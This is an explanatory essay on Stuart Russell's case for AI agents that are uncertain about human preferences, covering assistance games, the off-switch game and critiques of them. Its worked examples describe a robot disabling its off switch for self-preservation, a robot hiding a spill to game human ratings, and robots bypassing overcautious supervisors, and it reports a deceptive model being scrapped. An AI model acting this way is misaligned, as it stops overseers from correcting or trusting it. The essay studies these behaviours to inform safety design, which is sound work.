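# Stuart Russell's case for AI agents that are uncertain about what humans want

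## Why a fixed objective makes a capable agent dangerous, and two responses

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the usual way of building artificial intelligence will fail as machines become more capable. That approach gives a machine an objective and leaves it to find the best way to achieve it. Russell would instead build machines that try to do what people want, start out unsure what that is, and let people correct or stop them. Other prominent researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, largely agree about the danger but think it safer to build powerful systems that pursue no goals in the world.

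Russell helped to write down the view of AI that he now wants to replace. He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use, according to the Bennett School's profile *Stuart Russell*. He also founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), and the Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Stuart Russell*. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021).

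### Agents and expected utility

Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring about outcomes it ranks higher. AI textbooks often use the word more broadly, for anything that perceives and acts, including a thermostat. Agency comes in degrees. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat it as depending on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and how wide a range of actions it has. They illustrate the last factor with a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but have no way to act on the world.

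An agent's objective determines how it ranks outcomes. The usual way to write one down is to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent rarely knows what an action will lead to, it also needs a probability distribution, which lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A rational agent, in the textbook sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility.

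Suppose someone sends a robot out for coffee and scores the results at 10 for a quick coffee, 6 for a slow one and 0 for none. The nearest café is quick but sometimes runs out, so the robot estimates a 0.7 chance of a quick coffee there and a 0.3 chance of none. A more distant café is slow but never runs out. The near café has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the far one has 6, so the robot goes to the near one. If the chance of success there fell to 0.5, its expected utility would be 5 and the robot would go to the far one.

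### The standard model and King Midas

Russell calls building AI this way, by giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise, the standard model. In the slides for his lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he attributes the same approach to control theory, statistics, operations research and economics. He thinks the mistake lies in how the field defines intelligence. We call people intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and the field applied the same definition to machines. But people need machines to achieve human objectives, and a machine that achieves its own objective will do that only if someone has written the human objectives down completely and correctly.

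For a long time the difference hardly mattered. In an October 2026 interview, reported in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell describes a laboratory robot that can only move around the building. Its orders are to go to the lift, greet a visitor on its screen and bring the visitor back. The robot can do so few things that a person can foresee most of what might happen. Problems arise when a system has many more options and acts in the outside world.

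Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food, drink and family. The wish was precise but left out things that Midas cared about and had not thought to mention. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), Russell holds that this will always happen, because nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are.

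Greater capability makes a fixed objective more dangerous because it gives the agent more actions to choose from. Suppose the robot is now standing in a queue, and its objective counts only the minutes it saves. Waiting its turn saves none, pushing in saves four and upsets people, and using a Taser on the other customers (Russell's own joke, from the slides) saves six. If the robot can only wait, it does no harm. If it can do all three, it will use the Taser, which saves two more minutes than pushing in but does enormous harm that its objective doesn't count. The larger the set of actions, the more likely it is to contain one that scores a little better on what the designers wrote down and far worse on what they left out.

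Russell's favourite real example is social media, where companies set recommendation algorithms to maximise clicks, hoping the algorithms would learn what people like. An algorithm can also get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict, and Russell believes the algorithms did this. He gives no measurements of it in the slides, so the example is better taken as an illustration of how the standard model could fail than as a documented failure.

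Russell now thinks that hoping to fix all this by getting the objective right is part of the problem. The October interview followed OpenAI's decision to scrap a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. But according to InternetUA, he also told his interviewer that he regretted introducing the term "alignment" for goals in 2014. People take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable.

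### The incentive to avoid shutdown

Russell also argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. As he puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This matters because a badly stated objective would be tolerable if people could always notice the damage and turn the machine off. Alan Turing suggested this safeguard in a 1951 radio talk, when he spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments".

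The robot's trip to the near café was worth 7. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that somebody switches it off on the way, in which case there is no coffee and the score is 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone, the trip is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 on average. If it can disable the switch before setting out, and the delay lowers the score by 0.1, the trip is worth 6.9, so the robot disables the switch. It does this even though its objective doesn't include survival. Staying on is an instrumental goal, one that is useful for reaching some other goal, and it is useful for nearly all of them. This answers an objection from the earlier debate that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, reports that objection.

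The same calculation shows the argument's limits. The robot gains by disabling the switch only when the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds the value lost in disabling it. With a one in a hundred chance of shutdown, the gain is 0.07, less than the 0.1 lost, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The claim about "almost any goal" therefore concerns the direction of the incentive much more than its strength. Greater capability tends to strengthen the incentive, because a more capable machine can have more value at stake and easier ways to protect it. The machine must also be able to act against a shutdown. A chess program loses every game in which someone pulls the plug, but it can't prevent this because it can only move pieces.

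Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found one exception, though few people would want to rely on it for their safety. If the person with the off switch never makes a mistake, a machine that is sure of its objective has nothing to gain by disabling the switch, because the person will press it only when that is the right thing to do.

### Goals learned from people

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit the standard model less neatly. Their developers first train them to predict how human writing continues, and nobody writes down a goal for them to pursue in the world. Russell thinks this has made matters worse. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (July 2024), he argues that people's goals shape what they do and write. A system trained to imitate that behaviour will probably come to contain something like the mechanism that produced it, since that is the simplest way to reproduce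 it. So it will acquire human goals and pursue them on its own account instead of helping people with theirs. He points to chatbots that have tried to persuade users to marry them, a normal aim for a person but a deviant one for a machine. By November 2026 he had applied the argument to survival, warning that systems trained on human data could learn self-preservation and take "pre-emptive" action against humans (Hindustan Times, *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, 2026).

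The inference is plausible but not conclusive. Someone predicting the next line of a novel has to keep track of what the characters want without wanting it too, and a language model might do the same. The marriage proposals are consistent with both explanations, since there are many love stories to imitate. Russell also draws the contrast with fixed objectives too sharply. Bengio and colleagues say that current general-purpose systems are trained mainly to continue text and to give answers that human raters like. The second kind of training optimises a score, so these systems could inherit both problems. Bengio and colleagues expect that self-preservation could arise from either kind of training.

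A machine's instrumental reason to stay on lasts only as long as staying on serves its objective, so a different objective might remove it. But a wish to survive copied from people would be a goal in its own right, and could outlast that change. In the 2024 talk, Russell recommends uncertainty about the objective as a way to avoid "at least the first problem", the badly specified objective, and he does not say that it solves the second.

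### Two responses

The first response is to remove agency. If systems resist shutdown because they are trying to reach some outcome, then a system that pursues no outcome has no such reason to resist. Bengio and colleagues propose building a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and give probabilities for the answers to questions, without acting to bring anything about. They hope it could do much of the scientific work people want from AI and also check the actions of any agents that others still build. Developers would have to change course to adopt the proposal, since the leading companies are putting their effort into agents that plan and act across almost any task.

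Russell would still build agents, but make them uncertain about the objective. In his slides, the coffee robot reasons again about being switched off. The human might switch it off, but only if it is doing something wrong. The robot doesn't know what "wrong" is, but it knows that it doesn't want to do it, so it should let the human switch it off. The mathematical form of this idea is an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share the human's payoff, but only the human knows it at the start. Russell also wants legal red lines, a short list of things that no AI system may do, such as copying itself without permission.

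### The argument in five premises

Russell's claim that agents of this kind would be acceptable rests on five premises. The first three describe a design, the fourth is a prediction about how a machine built that way would behave, and the fifth is a claim about engineering.

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. "Preferences" covers everything a person cares about in how the future goes, and so a good deal more than the order the person gave. The machine has no aims of its own, survival included.

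2. The machine is uncertain what those preferences are. It holds a probability distribution over them: perhaps 0.7 that its owner takes milk and 0.3 that she doesn't, with some chance too that she minds how it treats the rest of the queue.

3. Human behaviour is evidence about those preferences. Without this the second premise would do no work. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that can never learn more about its objective acts exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possibilities.

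4. Such a machine therefore defers, which means that it lets a human approve, correct or stop an action when it could have gone ahead. Russell and his co-authors prove this for a simple model, on assumptions about how well people judge what is good for them.

5. Developers can build such machines at the capability that matters, the level at which a machine with a fixed objective could resist human control. Russell conceded in 2024 that nobody could yet tell the public to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of these instead, and that the day was "still some distance away".

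## What an assistance game is

The first three of those premises are essentially the three principles of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019): the machine serves only human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and learns about them from human behaviour.

Russell chose the word "preferences" carefully. When he used to talk about "values", critics asked what gave scientists like him the right to decide which values a machine should hold. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* he replies that he meant the economist's sense of the word, in which anything can have a value, and sums up all he wants from machines as "give me the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race". The designer doesn't choose the preferences, because the machine has to learn them from the people it serves. "Behaviour" is just as broad a term. An order, a complaint or a choice of breakfast all count as evidence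 of what someone prefers, but none of them is conclusive.

In the standard model, the machine receives all the information it will ever have about its objective before it is switched on. In *Progress Report 2020*, Russell (2020) describes the main change from this model as a flow of information about preferences from human to machine while the machine is running.

### The formal definition

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses these principles mathematically as a game between a human, **H**, and a robot, **R**. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author, told Filan (2021) that he thinks of this game as the simplest case of an assistance game. The definition has the following parts, illustrated with a robot that makes coffee for its owner, Alice.

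| Symbol | What it stands for | In Alice's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Whether there is coffee, whether Alice is up |
| Aᴴ | The actions open to the human | Wash her face, pour coffee, answer a question |
| Aᴿ | The actions open to the robot | Make coffee, ask a question, wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Making coffee produces coffee, unless the beans have run out |
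| Θ | The set of preferences the human might have; θ is the one she does have | Takes milk, or takes it black |
| R | The reward, a number that depends on the state, both actions and θ | 10 for coffee as she likes it, 0 otherwise |
| P₀ | The prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ | 0.7 for milk, 0.3 for black |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less | Just under 1: coffee now is slightly better than coffee later |

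The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose an action, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. T then determines the next state. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward, where a reward received t steps into the game is multiplied by γᵗ.

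The robot learns by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability that a person with that θ would act the way the robot observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose it sees Alice pour herself a coffee without milk, and it assumes that people who take milk skip it one time in ten, while people who take their coffee black always skip it. The products are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for taking milk and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for taking it black, so the probability that she takes milk falls from 0.7 to 0.07 / 0.37, or about 0.19. The "one time in ten" is part of the human model, the robot's assumption about how behaviour depends on preferences, and the accuracy of the conclusion depends on that assumption.

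If P₀ gives all its probability to a single θ, the robot knows the objective from the start and the game reduces to the standard model.

The definition's oddest assumptions are that the human knows θ perfectly and that θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that one can read θ in two ways, each of which strains one of these assumptions. θ could be what would be good for Alice over her whole life, which may well be fixed but which she hardly knows. It could also be what she feels like today, and though she knows that well enough, it will be different tomorrow. He and his colleagues later studied a version in which the human has to find out what she likes. For example, someone who has never tasted tea or coffee might pick tea the first time, and a robot that always served her tea after that would be inferring too much from one choice.

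### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human teaches and the robot learns because the two share a payoff, even though the definition doesn't require either behavior. They show this with a game about office supplies.

A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the robot at first considers every value equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, one paperclip and one staple, or two staples. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

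The robot has the simpler choice, which depends only on m, its average estimate of θ. To the robot, 90 paperclips are worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. The robot should make paperclips when m is above 5/9, staples when m is below 4/9, and the mixed batch in between. With no evidence, m is 0.5, so it makes the mixed batch.

Suppose a human works as if the robot weren't there. Two paperclips are worth 2θ to her, one of each is worth 1, and two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), so she makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5 and two staples whenever it is below. A robot that expects this and sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips.

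A human who knows that the robot will follow her lead should consider what both of them will make. If she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, for a total value of 92θ. If she makes one of each, the robot makes the mixed batch, for a total of 51. If she makes two staples, the total is 92(1 − θ). So she should make two paperclips only when 92θ > 51, or when θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). By symmetry, she should make two staples only when θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). In between, she should make one of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report these same thresholds. The robot has no reason to change its replies, because its average estimates of θ after the three signals are about 0.78, 0.5 and 0.22.

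Their example uses θ = 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes the mixed batch and the total is 51. She accepts the slightly worse result to teach the robot.

Averaged over all values of θ, the pair would earn 51.5 if the robot ignored her actions. They earn 69 if she acts as she would alone and the robot interprets her actions that way. Deliberate teaching raises this to about 69.27, and they would earn 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start. Almost all the benefit here comes from the robot paying attention to what she does. Teaching matters only when she is nearly indifferent between the two products, where it adds up to 5 points.

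Teaching can matter more in larger problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid, where some places are better than others, before the robot has to act alone. If there are two good areas, a human who goes straight to the best place and stays there shows the robot little besides where that place is. A human who visits both areas gives up some reward but teaches the robot far more. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the teaching demonstrations did better on every measure. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a faster method to solve larger games and again found that the human teaches the robot.

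Teaching relies on a code, though, and both players have to know it. The office pair could also agree on the reverse code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips". With θ = 0.9 this earns them 81.2, slightly less than the 82.8 they would get from the natural code. But if the robot doesn't know about the agreement, it makes 90 staples and they get 9.2. Hadfield-Menell described this trade-off to Filan. An arbitrary code can carry any amount of information about what somebody wants, but there is no limit to how badly things can go when the two sides read it differently. Doing the task while the robot watches conveys less, but misreadings do much less harm.

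Solving such games is hard in general because the robot has to keep track of a probability for every θ and plan around how those probabilities might change. The method of Malik and colleagues removes an exponential factor from the computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version that the same pair plays repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell said in 2021 that assistance games were primarily a tool for analysis. He didn't think that designing a system of that time as the solution to an assistance game would, on its own, do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

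### Four other ways to get coffee

In an example from Hadfield-Menell, a new robot watches Alice get up, wash her face, make coffee and drink it. The next morning, a robot that plays the assistance game well makes the coffee while she is washing, so that it is ready when she comes out. Other ways of learning from people fail in this example, each for a different reason.

An imitating robot copies what Alice did yesterday. It goes to the bathroom and washes its face, then makes coffee whether or not she already has some. It may also spill a little coffee if she did.

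Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to develop in the late 1990s, starts from behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. A robot that infers Alice's reward in this way can improve on her methods, but if it takes that reward as its own, its goal will be to drink the coffee. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher in the field, people did consider a similar plan on a large scale, in which they would infer a reward function for human values from a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it.

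A robot that adopts Alice's reward would want to drink coffee itself, but this is easy to fix by telling it to serve her reward instead. A harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning treats Alice as though she doesn't know the robot is there. She might go out of her way to show it where the spare beans are so that it learns how to make coffee, and a robot that assumes she is just making coffee will misread her actions.

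*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives a case in which this misreading leaves the person with no way to correct the robot. A person and a robot take turns building a shape out of blocks, starting with two already stacked. The person wants a squat shape, but the robot gives that a probability of 0.25 and a tall L 0.75. Somebody working alone would have to put the next block at the side to build the squat shape, but could put it at the side or on top to build the L, and would do each half the time. So when the person puts a block at the side, the robot's probability for the squat shape rises only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4, and it carries on with the L. Putting the block on top would only confirm the L. A robot that expects to be taught infers the squat shape from a block at the side, because anybody who wanted the L would have made that clear by putting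 the block on top. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works for a class of games in which a single action can reveal the goal, a condition that real kitchens often won't meet.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, people say which of two outputs they prefer. A model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the system towards outputs that the model scores highly. Alice might compare recordings of two mornings. If the robot has spilled coffee on the carpet and moved a chair over the stain, the recording looks as good as one in which it cleaned up, so she gives it the same rating. In an assistance game, her rating is only evidence about θ. The stain lowers the reward whether or not she sees it, so the robot gains nothing by hiding it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) lists removing incentives to deceive as one of the advantages of assistance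 games over RLHF.

The contrast between RLHF and assistance games is less sharp than it sounds, because RLHF is a way of training a system and an assistance game describes what the finished system should do. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who did his doctorate at Russell's centre, makes this distinction on the podcast TalkRL. Developers could in principle use human feedback to train a system that behaves as the game prescribes, though the game rules out treating the rating itself as the goal.

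A merely obedient robot makes coffee when Alice says "coffee" and otherwise stands still. One morning, half asleep, she asks for coffee, forgetting that she has to fast before a blood test. The obedient robot makes it, while the assistant, if it knows about the test, reminds her. Work at CHAI on obedience found that a robot performs best when it obeys some orders but not all, and Russell compares this with semi-autonomous cars, which don't let the driver override everything. He also concludes from this work that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

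### Why not learn first and act afterwards?

A simpler design would use one part to work out what Alice wants and a separate part to do it. Shah and his colleagues call this reward learning, and in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) they argue that a single system should do both jobs together. Shah illustrates the argument on TalkRL with an example about a pie.

A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She is equally likely to want apple, blueberry or cherry, and all three use the same crust. An assistant makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. Suppose the right pie is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 1, and each hour Alice waits subtracts 2. If the robot guesses, it can expect 10/3 + 2/3 = 4. If it does nothing until it can ask, the whole pie then takes two hours and it gets 10 − 4 =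 6. If it makes the crust in advance, it needs only one more hour and gets 10 − 2 = 8.

The two-part robot can't form the third plan, because its planning half chooses the best actions for the current guess about Alice without taking into account that an answer is coming. Alternating between a few steps of learning and a few of acting doesn't fix this, since neither half can take into account what the other will do later.

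Combining learning and helping also lets the robot judge which questions are worth asking. A robot whose only goal is to learn θ may ask Alice when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would hide if Martians landed, because all three answers are informative about her preferences. An assistant asks questions to decide what to do, so it puts off the one about Martians until a landing looks likely. It can also learn and help at the same time. If it sees Alice getting out ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away instead of waiting for the next pie.

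Shah and his colleagues show that the two designs coincide in one special case, when all the communication happens in a first phase and all the action in a second, so assistance can do everything that reward learning can. However, the argument compares ideal versions of both, and Shah says it leaves aside how to build them. Tracking the probability of every reward function Alice might have takes far too much computation for any realistic list of them. He still thinks developers should aim for systems that reason in this combined way.

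### Asking, caution and leaving things alone

Russell writes that machines built on the three principles "behave cautiously and defer to humans" and allow people to switch them off. The kitchen example shows where the caution and deference come from, but the proof about switching off requires a separate game.

The robot asks a question when the answer is worth more than the interruption. It gets a reward of 10 for choosing what Alice wants and 0 for choosing wrongly. If the robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Alice takes milk, guessing has an expected reward of 7. If the interruption reduces the reward by 1, asking yields 9, so the robot asks. Once the probability has risen to 0.95, guessing has an expected reward of 9.5, so the robot stops asking.

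In this framework, a cautious action is one that turns out tolerably well for every θ the robot still considers possible. The robot might bring the coffee black with a jug of milk beside it. The mixed batch in the office game is also cautious, since it is worth 50 whatever the human prefers. But the robot makes that batch only because 50 is more than the 45 it would expect from making 90 of a single item. If it could make 110 of a single item, its expected reward without evidence would be 110 × 0.5 = 55, and it would make only one product. A human with θ = 0.1 might then receive 110 paperclips, worth 11 to her. Uncertainty about preferences therefore doesn't guarantee caution, because an agent that maximises expected reward will take a risk whenever doing so raises that expectation. Designers who want more caution have to add it, and one way that Shah mentions is to have the robot maximise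 its worst-case reward.

The tendency to leave things alone comes from a different source, the state in which the robot finds the world. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, consider a cleaning robot whose reward leaves out the vase in its way. Alice has lived in the house for years and has had plenty of chances to break the vase. If she didn't mind broken vases, it would probably be broken by now. So a robot that knows vases can break and can't be mended can infer, from one look at the room, that she would rather keep it whole.

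A room also contains things that Alice doesn't like, such as yesterday's dishes, so Shah says the robot should look at where people put their effort. He says a robot that did this for the whole world would learn that people care a great deal about food, because they have built fleets of ships and lorries to move it. It would also conclude that rich countries care only slightly about hunger elsewhere. He thinks that is a fair reading of what those countries do, though perhaps not the lesson we would want a robot to learn.

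### Russell's objection to "alignment"

According to InternetUA, Russell called perfect alignment unattainable and objected in October 2026 to the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to work by itself.

Both objections are consistent with the assistance game, in which the robot's knowledge of θ starts incomplete and may never become complete, and the robot keeps learning for as long as the game lasts. But the emphasis has shifted since 2016. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors ended their paper that year by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", and a machine that had converged would be perfectly aligned in the sense Russell now rejects.

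The office game suggests that Russell can give up convergence without losing much. The robot learns only which of three ranges θ falls in, yet the pair still earn 69.27 of the 69.28 they would get if it knew θ exactly. This is enough because the robot has only three possible actions. A machine with thousands of options would need to know much more about what people want to choose well.

The designers have to write down the preferences Alice might have, but not which one she has. If Θ contains only "milk" and "black", the robot will never find out that she would rather have tea.

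## Why uncertainty gives a machine reason to accept being switched off

A robot loses very little by asking Alice how she takes her coffee. Russell's fourth premise makes a harder demand, that the robot leave its off switch within her reach even when it thinks it is doing the right thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this case with the off-switch game, an assistance game in which the robot makes one move and the human replies at most once.

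### The game and its proof

Suppose Alice's robot finds a box of old papers in the hall and considers throwing it out. Call the value of this to Alice U. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over what it might be. The robot has three options:

- It can throw the box out straight away, which is worth U. Disabling the off switch first counts as part of this option.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
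- It can propose throwing the box out and wait. Alice then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Assume that Alice never makes a mistake, so she lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Proposing then earns U or 0, whichever is larger, written max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, so

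E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value under the robot's probabilities. The left side is the value of proposing, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. If the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative, the left side is strictly larger and deferring to Alice is the only best choice.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 that the papers are rubbish, in which case U is +10, and 0.2 that they are Alice's tax records, in which case U is −20. Throwing the box out has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Proposing it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because Alice stops the robot if the papers are her tax records. The difference of 4 comes from the 0.2 probability that she prevents a loss of 20.

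Decision theorists call this kind of gain the value of information, which is how much a decision improves if the decision-maker learns something first. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. Alice's use of the switch tells the robot whether U is positive or negative, so the robot has reason to keep it available to her. A lightning strike would tell the robot nothing about U. If lightning had a 0.2 chance of disabling the robot while it waited, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 it could expect from acting at once. Alice also has a 0.2 chance of stopping the robot, but she stops it exactly when U is negative.

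*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists three other ways researchers have tried to make a machine accept shutdown: making it indifferent to shutdown, preventing it from learning that shutdown is possible, and making it want to shut down. Uncertainty is attractive because it gives the machine a reason to keep the switch working but no reason to press it itself.

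The inequality holds however confident the robot is, but the gain can become very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob may book Alice an expensive hotel. If the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, booking is worth 10 and proposing it is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90 per cent sure she would like the hotel, booking is worth 40 and proposing it 40.5. Rob still proposes the booking, but gains only half a point by doing so. Relaxing any of the game's assumptions can easily reduce the value of proposing by more than that.

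### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the papers are rubbish or not. The robot then earns the 10 points only when the papers are rubbish and she gets it right, and it loses the 20 when they are tax records and she gets it wrong. Deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 20 = 8 − 12ε.

If she errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 6.8, still more than the 4 from acting. The two are equal when she errs one time in three. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by throwing the box out without asking.

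Wängberg and colleagues give a formula that covers any beliefs the robot might have, with separate error rates for good and bad actions. In the example, each percentage point added to the rate of wrongly stopping good actions lowers the value of deferring by 0.08, while each point added to the rate of wrongly allowing bad ones lowers it by 0.04. If Alice approves everything without looking, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting, so the robot loses nothing by asking her, but her approval protects nobody. If she is so nervous that she refuses everything, deferring is worth 0 and the robot should bypass her. This robot therefore has more reason to bypass an overcautious supervisor than a careless one, which most people designing an off switch probably don't intend.

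People presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human whose chance of approving an action rises smoothly with its value. With moderate noise in her decisions, she would wrongly stop the robot from clearing out rubbish 27 per cent of the time but let it throw out the tax records only 12 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is then worth about 5.4, but if the noise doubles, this falls to 3.9 and the robot acts alone.

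If the robot is certain what U is, it won't defer to a human who has any chance of making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for their model, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result with a different account of how people make mistakes.

Defenders first reply that a robot should not defer to everybody. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler has little idea, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

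The robot that made coffee before Alice's blood test showed that total obedience isn't ideal either. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders, and proved that the best such robot obeys all of them only if the human never errs. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee at breakfast, and that she names the wrong drink one time in five. She asks for tea on Monday and Tuesday and coffee on Wednesday. The probability of those three orders is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if she prefers tea and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if she prefers coffee. The robot is therefore 80 per cent sure that she prefers tea, and it makes tea on Wednesday. Alice may object, but if the robot's assumptions are correct, she gets what she likes more often than she would from an obedient robot.

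A robot could also disobey an order to stop. Milli and colleagues, who include Russell, accept a tradeoff between obedience and performance, and acknowledge that the robot's calculation is only as good as its model of the person. They therefore think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

A designer can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that too little confidence makes a robot ineffective, even though too much makes it hard to correct. They simulated a designer who exaggerates the robot's uncertainty about what a customer wants. The robot defers more readily but is less useful, because it can no longer tell which action is worth proposing, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

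### Whether the robot values the answer

Good's theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the philosopher Neth points out. Agents that follow some other decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and may turn down free information because it might be misleading. A machine also cannot be certain of always updating correctly, because exact updating is at least as hard as the travelling salesperson problem and any physical system can malfunction. Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced machine would know this about itself, and that even a tiny chance of updating wrongly creates some situations in which it should refuse to learn.

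Neth's point only partly applies to the off-switch game. If Alice is a perfect judge and her decision binds the robot, proposing is as good as acting when the papers are rubbish and 20 points better when they are tax records. Because proposing is never worse and sometimes better, it is attractive under risk-averse theories too. Neth's point does apply when Alice's answer could be wrong or when the robot decides for itself what to do with it.

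Aversion to risk may help in this game, since the worst outcome comes from acting. One risk-averse rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. Throwing out the box then scores −20 + 0.8² × 30 = −0.8, so a robot that can't ask would rather switch itself off. But this result depends on shutdown being safe, which it might not be for a robot in the middle of an operation. One of Neth's referees suggested that designers could avoid building agents that follow such rules. Neth replies that many people care about risk in this way and may want machines that act for them to do the same.

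Neth's other objection is that Rob might misunderstand Alice. He could hear "no" as "yes" over a bad line, or the reverse. Mathematically this is the same as human error, and even a small chance of it can remove Rob's reason to ask when he has little to gain from asking. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth somewhere between −40 and 60, he should ask unless the chance of mishearing is above about 31 per cent. If he thinks it is worth between −10 and 90, he should book without asking once that chance is above about 1.2 per cent.

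The best defence is that Rob stops asking only when he expects very little to go wrong. In the second case, a perfect answer would save Alice an average of half a point. This is reassuring as long as Rob's estimates are sound, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in the reward function can remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands.

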